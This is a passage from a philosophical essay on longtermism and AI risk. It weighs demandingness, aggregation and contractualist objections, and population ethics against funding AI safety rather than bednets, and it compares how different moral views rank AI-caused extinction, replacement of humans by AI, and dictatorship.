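The number of possible future lives can outweigh even enormous values of k. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Someone who could achieve slightly more than this by dying would have to die, unless she may value her own life at over a hundred million strangers' lives. Mogensen also uses a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1% chance that humanity spreads to the stars and future minds run on computers. On that assumption, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives, and k would have to be larger than that.

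If nothing smaller prevents absurd sacrifices, perhaps we should accept a huge k, but the same k also applies to ordinary rescues. Under plausible assumptions about risk, nobody has to accept more than an n/k chance of death to save n people for certain. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of driving 500 miles at one in a million. With k at a hundred million, a person would be allowed to refuse to drive more than five miles to save a stranger's life. With k at 10²⁰, they could refuse to drive a hundred metres to save all eight billion people now alive.

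A similar calculation applies to giving money rather than one's life. If we value a life at the $9.5 million that the US government typically spends to save one, $100 is worth about one 95,000th of a life to an American donor. Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, so k must be about 2,400 to excuse her from giving it. To excuse her from giving it to AI work, k must be about 9.5 million on the restricted estimate, and about 10¹⁷ if there are 10²⁴ future lives. These figures all depend on the money lowering the risk, so someone who rejects that assumption has no duty to give in the first place.

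### Is extreme poverty to blame?

Some utilitarians blame the state of the world, rather than their theory, for how much the theory demands. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford describes the present as a constant emergency, in which the rich could always save someone's life. Without that emergency, she thinks, impartial concern for others would leave room for the projects that Williams wanted to protect.

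Mogensen's reply is that utilitarianism would be just as demanding without any poverty. He uses the Ramsey model, in which a generation should save 97.5% of its output. To see where the figure comes from, suppose the generation holds capital K, which yields output of rK a year. A unit saved this year becomes 1 + r units next year, though there is a chance δ that nobody will be left to consume them. On the best path, moving a unit of consumption from one year to the next makes no difference to expected welfare, so the value of an extra unit must fall by about r − δ a year. Each 1% rise in consumption lowers that value by η%. Consumption must therefore grow at a rate g = (r − δ)/η. Capital has to grow at the same rate to support it, and that takes savings of gK. As a share of output, the generation saves

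s* ≈ gK/(rK) = (r − δ)/(ηr).

With r = 4%, δ = 0.1% and η = 1, capital of 100 yields 4 a year and must grow by 3.9, so the generation must save 97.5% of the yield. It may consume only the remaining 0.1, which is a thousandth of its wealth.

In this model, everyone in a generation has the same income, so there is no gap between rich and poor. The required saving rate never changes, so it is not a response to a temporary emergency. The economy simply offers high returns on investment. If these conditions count as unfavourable, it is hard to say what favourable ones would be.

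One objection is that the model ignores growth that doesn't come from saving. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whose version of the model Mogensen follows, replies that "capital" here includes skills and natural resources as well as machines, though he admits to "outrageous assumptions about the aggregation of capital". Mogensen adds that a moral theory can be at fault for its results in an imaginary economy, even one quite unlike ours. This will persuade people who test moral theories on imaginary cases, but the 97.5% figure is of very little use as a guide to what anyone should save today. The figure also doesn't show how much money AI safety work could usefully absorb.

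### When other people don't do their share

The philosopher Liam Murphy would limit each person's duty to her fair share. If every rich person helped the poor, each would have to give only a little. On Murphy's view, someone who does her part need not sacrifice more just because others do nothing.

Mogensen argues that this does not reduce the demands when the beneficiaries live in the far future, because the demands are heaviest when everyone complies. Savings continue to benefit people only if later generations also save. If our grandchildren were going to spend everything, we would have less reason to leave them as much. Similarly, preventing a catastrophe this century achieves more if later generations will be careful too.

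Murphy's limit doesn't reduce our duties on the ground that earlier generations failed in theirs, for example by saving too little or leaving us nuclear weapons. He compares a person's burden with what it would be if everyone complied from now on. He reasons that a living person's duty remains hers even when she neglects it, so it doesn't pass to anyone else, whereas the dead can no longer do their part. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defends a similar limit on the ground that people would shirk if they expected others to cover for them. That reason doesn't apply to the dead either, since they can't be tempted to shirk.

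Mogensen seems right about later generations, but for AI the behaviour of people alive today matters too. If 1% of the world's income were enough to deal with the risk and everyone paid the same share, Murphy's principle would let a donor stop at 1% of her own income. Greaves and Tarsney guess that less than 2% of world GDP might be enough for the main technological risks, which suggests a share of roughly that size. But it is hard to say what counts as enough, because with 10²⁴ lives at stake, a utilitarian would want to keep spending until another dollar did almost nothing to lower the risk.

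### A cap on sacrifice

A fixed cap on the total sacrifice that morality can require avoids this difficulty, and unlike k, it stays the same however many future people there are. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is such a cap, rich societies and nearly everyone in them are far below it. They are probably right, since most people on comfortable incomes could give away a tenth of their income, as members of Giving What We Can pledge to do, and still pursue the kinds of projects that Williams wanted to protect.

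A cap on how much people must give has strange results in extreme cases. Someone who had reached it could refuse to give one more dollar to save a million lives. Defenders of the cap will want an exception for emergencies, and longtermists may answer that this whole century is an emergency. In any case, whether people could give more is a separate question from where they should give it. The poor also have a claim on the extra money, and a donation to malaria charities counts as much toward the cap as an equal donation to AI safety.

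### Who pays when AI comes first?

The demandingness objection usually counts only the burdens a moral theory places on the people who obey it. Murphy and another philosopher, David Sobel, consider this unfair to utilitarianism. When the rich follow a theory that allows them to keep their money, poor people are left to starve or die of malaria, and those burdens are far heavier than anything utilitarians ask of the rich. The burdens people bear because others follow a theory are its passive demands.

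Mogensen had found this reply especially striking, but he thinks it fails once the far future takes priority. A utilitarian who puts the far future first must leave poor people without help, while other theories permit her to help them. Future people usually cannot complain that a less demanding theory made them worse off, because different people would have been born if the sacrifices it excused had been made. People whose lives are not worth living could complain, but a longer future will probably contain more of them. He concludes that utilitarianism is less plausible than it looked, though he grants that others will judge differently.

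Prioritising AI risk shifts the main burden away from the donor. Suppose a woman has been giving $4,000 a year to buy bednets and switches to AI safety. Her own life doesn't change, but over forty years, about forty people die whom her money would have saved. The usual demandingness objection doesn't cover them, because it considers only what a duty requires of the person who has it. Counting passive demands, the burdens on people who go without help, would include them. But they dispute her ranking of the two causes, and a prerogative to favour her own interests wouldn't answer that. Whether she ranked the causes correctly depends partly on whether many tiny chances of a benefit can outweigh a life saved now.

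How much the argument demands may also depend on what kind of duty a person has. Floris (2026) observes that philosophers have mainly discussed longtermism in terms of an undirected duty to do good, owed to nobody in particular. A sick child, by contrast, might have a claim to help, which would make the duty one owed to that child. The philosopher Harry Lloyd argues that mere nearness in time always strengthens the duty to save, much as special relationships strengthen other duties. On the restricted estimate, nearness would have to make the duty 4,000 times as strong for bednets to match AI work.

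The objection is strongest when applied to career choice. Giving money can leave the rest of a person's life unchanged, but a new career takes up most of the working week for decades. Greaves and MacAskill think the sacrifices involved are far smaller than any that people might have an absolute permission to refuse, and may be smaller than people suppose. This is plausible for a student who would enjoy either of two careers, but much less so for a teacher who loves teaching and would retrain only because work on AI is expected to do more good. A conditional duty to choose the more effective option doesn't apply to her either, because it holds only when both options require the same sacrifice from her.

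George's dilemma has a close parallel in AI. A researcher who believes AI companies are building something dangerous is offered a job at one, and if she refuses, someone less worried will take it. Accepting may well have the higher expected value. But if Williams was right, it also matters that she would be helping to build the thing she fears, and a reasonable prerogative would allow her to refuse.

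Slowing AI down for safety would burden everyone who stands to gain from AI, especially people whose illnesses it might help to cure. One contributor to *Summary thread*, an online discussion of *Essays on Longtermism*, complains that people are dying of diseases that biotechnology could cure while philosophers debate how to govern AI. He doesn't estimate how many people would die because of a delay. Some of those who wait would also benefit from the delay, if it kept them from dying in an AI catastrophe.

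The demandingness objection covers only part of this burden. It applies when someone tells a patient to support a delay even though he may die because of it, and a prerogative would let him oppose the delay. But if a government imposes the delay, he has to wait whether he agrees or not. His complaint is then about whether the government had good enough reasons for the delay and the authority to impose it.

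Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the usual case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. One reason to agree is that a government has no private life to protect from moral demands. But its citizens do, and any limit on what morality can require of them should also limit what a government may impose on them for the sake of the far future.

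## Can tiny benefits to very many outweigh a life saved now?

A donor with $4,000 can expect to save about one child's life by buying bednets. By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimates, the same money spent on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe would lower that risk by 4 in 100 billion. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, that adds up to 4,000 lives in expectation, but each future person's prospects improve only minutely. Work on AI risk takes priority only if we may add these improvements together and weigh the total against the child's life. Many philosophers deny that we may do this, even if future people have claims to help just as living people do.

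### Doubts about adding up

John Taurek argued that we are not obliged even to save five people rather than one. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), he imagined that one person needs all of a scarce drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six the same chance. He argued that nobody suffers the loss of five lives, because each person stands to lose only their own.

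T. M. Scanlon took a less extreme position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where the example of Jones in the transmitter room first appeared. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is right if it is allowed by some principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't combine their objections. We compare Jones's objection to an hour of painful shocks with each viewer's objection to missing the match, and his is stronger every time. When the claims on both sides are equal, Scanlon lets numbers break the tie, so he would give the drug to the five.

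Philosophers hold three main views about whether many weaker claims to help can together outweigh a stronger one. Under full aggregation they always can if there are enough of them, so enough headaches can outweigh a death. Under non-aggregation they never can, so we must meet the strongest individual claim however many weaker ones compete with it. Under partial aggregation, which Alex Voorhoeve defended in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014), they can only if the claims are close enough in strength. We may then save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death, but we may not let someone die to prevent headaches, however many there are.

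Critics of aggregation can accept that the option with the larger total benefit is better and still deny that we may choose it. Axiological strong longtermism could therefore be true but a poor guide to action. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, points out that the option with the best long-run effects might be impermissible. This makes the objection more threatening than the complaint that longtermism demands too much, which at most excuses people from doing what is best.

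### Claims before and after the outcome

The strength of a claim also depends on when we measure it. A person's ex ante claim is the difference that help would make to her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. An ex post claim belongs to whoever will suffer without help, even if nobody yet knows who that is. If the harm is uncertain, we discount the ex post claim according to how much the help changes the probability of that harm.

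Johann Frick used a vaccine example to defend the ex ante approach in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). In Heikkinen's simplified version, a million children will die unless they all receive the same vaccine. Vaccine A fails in 1% of children, so 10,000 will die, but nobody can tell which. Vaccine B works for everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, who will die. Ex post, the vaccines are equally bad, since 10,000 children die either way. Ex ante, A gives each child a 1% risk of death while B makes death certain for 10,000 identifiable children, and most people would choose A.

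Other cases show why the ex post approach is attractive. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a disease that will kill exactly one of a million people. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone nauseous. Ex ante, nobody has a claim to the pill, because each person would rather run the one-in-a-million risk than take it. But ex post, somebody's life depends on it, and that person's claim outweighs anyone's claim to avoid nausea, so the ex post approach favours giving everyone the pill even though nobody wants it.

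### What each view implies for $4,000

The philosopher Emma Curran has applied these distinctions to longtermism most fully. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist who can either pay to treat ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. It would save 50 lives in expectation and the treatment only 10, but she argues that anyone sceptical of aggregation must treat the patients. Her example is generous to AI research, because it reduces each person's risk 12,500 times as much as $4,000 would on Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

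Suppose a donor can spend $4,000 either on saving one particular child from certain death or on AI work that would save 4,000 future lives in expectation. Judged ex ante, by what each person stands to gain before the outcome is known, the child's claim on the money is 25 billion times as strong as any future person's. If claims can only be compared one person at a time (non-aggregation), the donor must save the child. Full aggregation adds everyone's claims together, so on that view she should fund the AI work, because it saves more lives in expectation.

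For partial aggregation, the question is whether the future people's claims are strong enough to count. On Voorhoeve's view, which is based on personal prerogatives, a small claim counts against a large one only if the person who has it could permissibly put herself first. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across the road and must cross to help, despite a very small chance that a car will kill him. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure for driving, a risk of 4 in 100 billion is about that of driving thirty metres. Nobody could permissibly refuse to drive that far to save a child, so by the same test the future people's claims don't count.

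Under the ex post approach, what matters is whether somebody will die, however small each person's chance is. This would support the case for AI work if the risks were independent. If each of 10¹⁴ people separately faced a slightly lower risk of death, the donation would almost certainly save about 4,000 of them, and their claims would be as strong as the child's. But an AI catastrophe would strike everyone or no one. The donation has a one in 25 billion chance of preventing it, and otherwise saves nobody. Ex post, there are therefore 10¹⁴ claims against death, each discounted to a 25-billionth of its full strength.

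| View | Ex ante | Ex post, shared risk | Ex post, independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | AI work | AI work | AI work |
| Partial aggregation | The child | The child | AI work |
| Non-aggregation | The child | The child | AI work |

In *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, Curran (2022) thinks the difference between shared and independent risks matters because it changes what a donor can say to the people she doesn't help. If the risks are independent, she can tell the parents of a child she didn't help that thousands of others would otherwise have died, but if the risk is shared, she is almost certain that nobody would have died. Curran therefore rejects the principle that we should treat two policies alike whenever the expected number of deaths is the same.

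This is hard to reconcile with the idea that morality is about what we owe to individuals. A future person's prospects are the same whether she shares the risk with everyone or faces it separately. If that difference makes no individual's prospects better or worse, it is odd that it should decide whether the donor may help future people.

The philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk suggested that partial aggregationists could count the future people's claims by deciding which claims are close enough in strength before discounting for probability. A death from AI would then count as a death, just like the child's, and the discounted total would be 4,000 lives. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. The route would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on him. If we compare claims before discounting, his possible death rules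 out the passengers' convenience, however small the risk, so no airline could ever fly over anyone. This seems a decisive reason to discount first.

### Bednets don't save identified children either

The comparison so far has been unfair to AI work, because a bednet donor slightly lowers the risk of death for many children, most of whom would have survived anyway, rather than saving a particular dying child.

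GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 of the grant per death averted, though other funders will pay part of the distribution costs. According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, half of the nets would reach people anyway, so the grant would avert roughly one death for every 690 extra nets. If each extra net protected one child, each child's risk of death would fall by about 0.15 percentage points on average. The average benefit per person would be smaller if several people shared a net.

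A one-in-690 reduction in risk is still 36 million times as large as the reduction each future person would get if the same $4,000 went to AI work. Someone who could spare a child that one-in-690 risk by driving thirty metres would have to do it, so the future people's claims still don't count. Bednets also do well ex post, because the children's risks are largely independent. If they were fully independent, spending enough to avert one death on average would have about a 63% chance of saving at least one life and a 26% chance of saving two or more. Spending ten times as much would almost certainly save someone.

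But a non-aggregationist who measures claims ex ante may also have to reject bednets. Suppose it would cost $276 million to save one patient from certain death. Her claim is about 690 times as strong as that of any child who would get a net, so the non-aggregationist must save her and let tens of thousands of children die. Partial aggregation can avoid this result. A one-in-690 risk of death is about the same as the risk of driving 700,000 miles. Nobody has to take that risk for a stranger, so the children's claims are strong enough to be added together.

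*If contractualism, then AMF* is a 2023 Rethink Priorities report by the philosopher Bob Fischer, named after the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bednets. Fischer invites readers to imagine justifying a shift of money from bednets to existential risk when speaking to a desperately poor person whose child may die as a result. That is a real difficulty for longtermists. But the patient who needs $276 million could ask for a justification too, and strict contractualism would favour her over the children. Contractualism supports funding bednets only if no one has a stronger claim on the money, or if we relax the ban on adding up claims.

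Frick treats the strongest individual claim as only one of several things that make an act right. Total benefits matter too, so we are not required to save one identified person no matter how many unidentified people that would sacrifice. Heikkinen adopts this position and still prefers a charity that helps people alive now, but only by assuming that AI work doesn't have an overwhelming advantage in expected value. That advantage is 4,000 to one with 10¹⁴ future lives, which some would already call overwhelming, and 40 trillion to one with 10²⁴. Giving any weight to total benefits can therefore still lead to longtermism if the future population is large enough.

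### When each future person gains only a little

Heikkinen also objects to plans that would certainly work but give each person very little. In one of his cases, Lisa has $1 million for medical care and can either save one person's life now or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over several centuries. The foundation is reliable, but its benefit to each person is small, so both non-aggregation and partial aggregation imply that Lisa should save the life. A longtermist who adds up benefits across the centuries would set up the foundation.

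The case counts against some longtermist projects more than others. Curran considers bringing all future progress forward by five years, which might produce a vast total benefit but make each person only slightly better off. Preventing an AI takeover is different, because a takeover could kill people or leave them with terrible lives, and these harms are far worse than a minor ailment.

Heikkinen still thinks preventing extinction resembles Lisa's foundation. He suggests that even if coming into existence benefits a person, it benefits her less than escaping extreme poverty would. On that view, trying to prevent extinction has only a tiny probability of giving a vast number of people a moderate benefit. But this applies only to people who would otherwise never exist. People alive when a catastrophe strikes would lose their lives, and their claims to protection are as serious as a malaria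 patient's.

Longtermists could restrict their view to futures so bad that individuals in them would have very strong claims, such as futures full of extreme suffering. Heikkinen doubts that this would leave them many projects to fund, since each project would still have only a tiny chance of helping any particular person. He recommends that they argue for full aggregation instead. Doing so would give up one of longtermism's attractions, its supposed compatibility with quite different moral theories.

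### Does the objection prove too much?

Greaves and MacAskill reply that rejecting aggregation would excuse people from obvious duties. Their examples are a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a citizen deciding whether to vote or join an important protest, and someone deciding whether to cut her carbon emissions. Each of these acts gives any other individual only a tiny expected benefit. Yet at least some are clearly duties, and they think the best explanation is that so much is at stake in total.

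In a footnote to their paper, prompted by an anonymous referee, they make the important concession that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. Heikkinen points out that small benefits still count under partial aggregation, but they can't outweigh much stronger claims. A citizen may ordinarily have a duty to vote, but if she passes a drowning child on the way to the polling station, she should save the child and miss the vote.

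Heikkinen adds that the examples raise a separate problem of how an act can be wrong when it makes almost no difference to a harm that many people cause together. Full aggregation doesn't automatically solve this problem, because adding up the effects of one person's act on everyone is different from adding up the acts of many people. The duty to vote could also have other explanations, for example that citizens owe it to one another.

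Curran gives a harder case, in which protecting many people does mean giving up saving an identified person. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city, and an engineering project would remove the danger. The same money could instead save Donald, who will otherwise certainly die of an illness. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and surely a government may choose it. Yet each resident faces only a one-in-2,000 risk of death, and because the risk is shared, the chance that anyone in the city will die is also one in 2,000. A contractualist must therefore save Donald whether she measures claims ex ante or ex post. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept.

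She suggests that contractualists could judge a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of each project in it. If 6,000 unconnected projects each have a one-in-2,000 chance of saving a city, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. The government can then point to people it expects to save. She doubts that the same defence would work for catastrophic risks, because each project changes the probabilities so little that no feasible programme would include enough of them.

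She also identifies two weaknesses in this defence. First, a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone seems worth funding, but a claim discounted by 30% still loses to the claim of someone facing certain death unless some aggregation is allowed. Second, a project that contributed nothing could be justified as part of the programme, as long as it did no harm and didn't take money from people with stronger claims.

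Her other suggestion is to look further ahead. A volcano that is unlikely to erupt this century may well erupt eventually, and engineers know how to protect the city when it does. She argues that most longtermist projects have a small chance of success because we can't reliably control the distant future, and a longer time frame doesn't give us more control. Her argument applies better to a plan to improve the politics of the year 10,000 than to AI safety. If AI wiped out humanity this century, no one would be alive in the year 10,000, so the uncertainty is about whether safety work would prevent a catastrophe in the coming decades.

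### Trouble for the critics of aggregation

AI also provides a stronger version of the volcano case. Suppose a policy would remove a 5% risk that AI kills everyone. The risk is shared, so there is a 95% chance that the policy saves nobody. Each person's claim to the policy is at most a twentieth as strong as the claim of a patient who will certainly die without treatment. A non-aggregationist, who compares claims one at a time, would have to treat the patient and leave eight billion people at risk. No government should accept that, so strict non-aggregation can't settle how much to spend on reducing AI risk.

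Partial aggregation does better, because a 5% risk of death is serious enough to count. But Heikkinen, citing the philosopher Joe Horton, says it faces severe difficulties in cases that involve risk or repeated choices. Even in a simple choice, it can rank the options in a circle. Suppose losing a leg is close enough to death for the claims to be added up, and losing a finger is close enough to losing a leg, but not to death. Then we should save a thousand legs instead of one life, and a million fingers instead of a thousand legs, but one life instead of a million fingers. If all three options are available, then whichever we choose, there is another we should have chosen instead.

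Another problem with ex ante views is that new information can change their conclusion even if it doesn't change what happens to anyone. In the vaccine case, suppose a test revealed which 10,000 children vaccine A would fail to protect. Those children would then have the same claim against A as the children with the gene have against B. The reason to prefer A would disappear, even though the same number of children would die. It is strange that a vaccine should be easier to justify because nobody has done the test.

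In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) writes that he still finds the idea that we must be able to justify our actions to others appealing, but that it may have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from it. One can doubt the theory and still be sure that we should rescue Jones.

### One donation or the whole policy?

How much the objection matters for AI depends on the size of the risk and on what we count as a single choice. In the survey of researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite, the median estimate was 5%. For comparison, GiveWell's figures imply that malaria contributes to the deaths of about 4.7% of Congolese children before they turn five. GiveWell is estimating deaths that happen every year, while the researchers were giving their opinion about an unprecedented event. But if the researchers are right, everyone alive has about as strong a claim to protection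 from AI as a newborn in Congo has to protection from malaria.

A single donation still does almost nothing to meet that claim. Suppose the risk is 5% and $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. Each person's risk then falls by one in 2,000, as it does for each resident in the volcano case. A $4,000 donation lowers it by one in 500 million, which is about the risk of driving a mile. A person may refuse to drive 250,000 miles to save a stranger, but may not refuse to drive one mile. So on partial aggregation, people's claims to the billion-dollar programme count against the claims of children who need nets, but their claims to any one donation do not count against them.

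Nets differ from AI spending because each gift protects different children. If 69,000 people jointly pay for GiveWell's grant, each gift still buys enough extra nets to lower hundreds of children's risk by one in 690. AI spending lowers the same risk for everyone, so dividing it among more donors makes each donor's effect on each person smaller. Suppose 250,000 people have $4,000 each. If each considers only her own gift, partial aggregation implies that all of them should buy nets, even if it would imply that one person with the whole $1 billion should fund AI safety.

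It is better to decide whether these claims count by looking at the whole policy rather than at each donation separately. A billionaire's duties can't depend on whether she writes one cheque or 250,000. Contractualism also supports this answer, because it tests principles that everyone could follow, and a principle for donors covers all their gifts. We can exclude useless projects by requiring that a donation contribute something to the policy's success. The size of its contribution then affects how it compares with other uses of the money, but not whether the people it protects have claims worth counting.

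Judging whole policies doesn't answer the objection to every longtermist project. Finding the remaining large asteroids would lower each person's risk by only about as much as driving three metres less, or even slightly under that. AI policy lowers it far more if the risk from AI is 5%. But on Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious figure of 0.1%, spending a billion dollars lowers each person's risk by only one in 100,000. That is about the risk of driving 5,000 miles, and it isn't obvious whether someone may refuse to drive that far to save a child's life.

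## Is it bad if future people never exist?

Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the smaller war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and their descendants might go on for a very long time.

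How much worse it is for a war to kill everyone than to kill 99% of people depends on whether people who never exist count. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger kills another 80 million. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. But if the larger war also prevents 10¹⁴ future lives, and each counts as much as a death, the difference between the two wars is more than 12,000 times the difference between peace and the smaller war. Matthew Rendall quotes an estimate that the larger war would be something like a million times worse than the smaller.

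These figures assume that the survivors would recover. In many standard population models, each generation's size is proportional to the last, so if a catastrophe killed 99% of people, every later generation would also be 99% smaller than it would have been. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden use such models to question whether preventing extinction is uniquely valuable. They accept that it is worth a great deal, but deny that it must be the most cost-effective option. Real populations have often recovered from plagues and wars, so Parfit's assumption of recovery seems reasonable as long as the land can still feed people.

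### The cost of the total view

Total utilitarianism supports Parfit's ranking because it treats the absence of a happy life as a loss. It also leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion. In *Parfit's Puzzle*, Kitcher (2000) describes ten billion people with excellent lives and a vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living. If an excellent life is worth 100 units and a life barely worth living is worth 1, the ten billion people have a total of one trillion units. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living have twice that total, so total utilitarianism ranks their world as better.

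The conclusion is hard to avoid even without assuming the total view. Suppose there are ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100, and ten billion more are added on a distant continent with a wellbeing of 50. Nobody is worse off and the newcomers are glad to be alive, so this doesn't seem to make things worse. Changing everyone's wellbeing to 80 then seems an improvement, because it raises the total and the average and removes the inequality. Twenty billion people at 80 would therefore be better than ten billion at 100, and repeating such steps leads to an enormous population with barely good lives.

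On the average view, an outcome is better the higher its average welfare. This blocks the argument at the first step, because the newcomers lower the average from 100 to 75. But the view has the worse implication that if everyone is in agony at −100, adding people in agony at −50 is an improvement. And if the average covers everyone who has ever lived, then on this view extinction is a loss only if future people would have had better lives than past people did.

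### Making happy people

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed this up by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child deprive no child of anything, and Parfit's larger war is worse than the smaller one because it kills more people, not because later generations never exist.

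*Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, a dialogue by Holden Karnofsky, presents the opposite intuition. In it, everyone who could ever exist stands in one place, and more than 99.999% of them are merely possible people. Someone alive today could prevent 10,000 deaths, or could lower the risk of extinction by 1% of 1% of 1% of 1% and so help 100 million people in the crowd. This image assumes the point in dispute, because it treats people who are never conceived as if they already existed and had something to lose.

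Most people who like Narveson's slogan still object to creating miserable lives. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, defines the asymmetry as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones. On this view, a couple ought not to conceive if they know that any child of theirs would have a short life full of suffering, but they may choose not to conceive even if they know the child would be happy.

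The asymmetry can lead to the alarming conclusion that we ought to let humanity die out. Any long future will contain some people who suffer so much that their lives are not worth living. Those lives would count against humanity continuing, while happy lives would count for nothing.

Mogensen describes a way to avoid this. Some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. Saving a stranger at great risk to yourself justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but you don't have to take the risk. If the happiness of future people is a reason of this kind, it can justify letting humanity continue despite the miserable lives, without obliging anyone to create happy ones. Jeff McMahan considered a similar proposal, in which the good in a life could cancel only the bad in that same life. Under that proposal, one person's happiness could never offset another's misery, so it wouldn't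 help here.

Risk makes the problem harder. Suppose a couple could have a child with a 99% chance of a happy life and a 1% chance of a terrible one. If only the chance of a terrible life counts, it would be wrong to have the child, and every real pregnancy carries some such risk. Thomas proposes principles that reduce risky choices to choices without risk. Roughly, we can treat the couple's choice like a choice to create a hundred children, one of whom will certainly be miserable. If the 99 happy lives can justify the miserable one, the couple may take the risk. The basic asymmetry leaves open whether they can, so Thomas develops several versions of it. The answer also matters for extinction, since humanity's future could include both happy and miserable lives.

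### When different people will exist

Person-affecting views also have trouble with choices that change who is born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. If the same people would have been born anyway, the technician has plainly harmed them.

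Now suppose the leak results from a national energy policy. The policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries nobody alive would have existed without it. That includes the leak's victims, whose lives were worth living until the leak. The non-identity problem is that choosing the policy seems wrong even though it makes none of the victims worse off.

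Wide person-affecting views solve the non-identity problem by ignoring people's identities when comparing populations. If ten billion people will exist under either of two policies, the better policy is the one under which people have better lives, even if they are different people. On these views, adding happy people still doesn't make an outcome better. Narrow views compare only how the same individuals fare in each outcome, so they can't rank two futures with entirely different populations. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views for that reason.

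### Four kinds of AI catastrophe

Greaves and MacAskill claim that the case for AI work survives most disputes about population, because many people will exist either way. To test this claim, we need to separate four outcomes. AI might kill everyone and leave nothing behind. It might replace people with AI systems that have welfare, meaning their lives can go well or badly for them. It might replace people with systems that have no welfare. Or people might survive under a lasting dictatorship.

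The table compares each outcome with a good human future. It leaves out the harm to people alive when the catastrophe happens, which matters under all these views.

| Outcome | Total view | Average view | Wide person-affecting view | Asymmetric view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with nothing after it | All future welfare is lost | A loss if future lives would have been better than past ones | No loss | No loss, and no future misery |
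| AI systems with welfare | Worse only if total welfare is lower | Worse only if average welfare is lower | Worse if the AI systems' lives go worse than people's would have | Seriously bad if the AI systems are miserable |
| AI systems without welfare | Same as extinction | Same as extinction | Same as extinction | Same as extinction |
| Lasting dictatorship over humans | Worse, and worse than extinction if misery outweighs happiness | Worse if it lowers the average | Worse if people's lives go worse | Seriously bad if people's lives are not worth living |

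The claim therefore fails for two of the four outcomes. If AI kills everyone, future welfare is the same whether the Earth is empty or full of machines that feel nothing, although the machines could still be worse if they spread through space and destroyed life elsewhere. On a person-affecting view, the absence of future people doesn't make either outcome bad.

The claim does hold for a lasting dictatorship on a wide person-affecting view, and even a small chance of one could matter. On the estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 spent on AI work was worth 100 lives. If a tenth of the risk comes from dictatorships, and living under one is as bad for each person as losing a whole life, the same $100 is worth 10 lives. That is still 400 times as much good as $100 spent on bednets does.

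But that calculation depends on the money reducing each kind of catastrophe by the same proportion, and research on making AI obedient could help a dictator. Someone with a person-affecting view should therefore care less about AI safety in general and more about who will control the systems.

On a narrow view, even the claim about dictatorship is doubtful. People born centuries into the regime would not have existed without it, so it isn't worse for them. The asymmetry still gives us a reason to prevent the regime if their lives are not worth living, but not if their lives are worth living but much worse than free people's would have been.

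### Would AI successors be a loss?

On the total view, being replaced by AI could be an improvement if the AI systems were happier than people or far more numerous. The economist Tyler Cowen put a similar case to Singer, in which aliens who would be happier on Earth than we are might eliminate us. Cowen doubted that any utilitarian would fight on the aliens' side, but Singer said he would. Commenters discussed the exchange under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a 2025 post by MacAskill. One accused Singer of supporting genocide. Another replied that the example assumes near-certainty that the aliens would be better off, which nobody could have in practice.

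A further difficulty with AI is that no agreed test shows whether a system has welfare. A society of happy machines might look just like a society of machines that feel nothing but have learned to describe happiness. On the total view, the first might be wonderful, while the second would be worthless. Total utilitarians therefore have a strong reason to avoid replacing humans with machines until they can tell the difference.

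People also disagree about successors that clearly have welfare. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Fin Moorhouse, who has written with MacAskill, describes two positions. On the "humanity forever" view, a future run by AI might contain none of what people care about, even if it were not morally offensive. Others hope for a "worthy successor" and expect the best futures to be radically different from human life today. Both sides want to prevent an obvious catastrophe, but may want very different futures if it is prevented.

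### Must we make future lives better?

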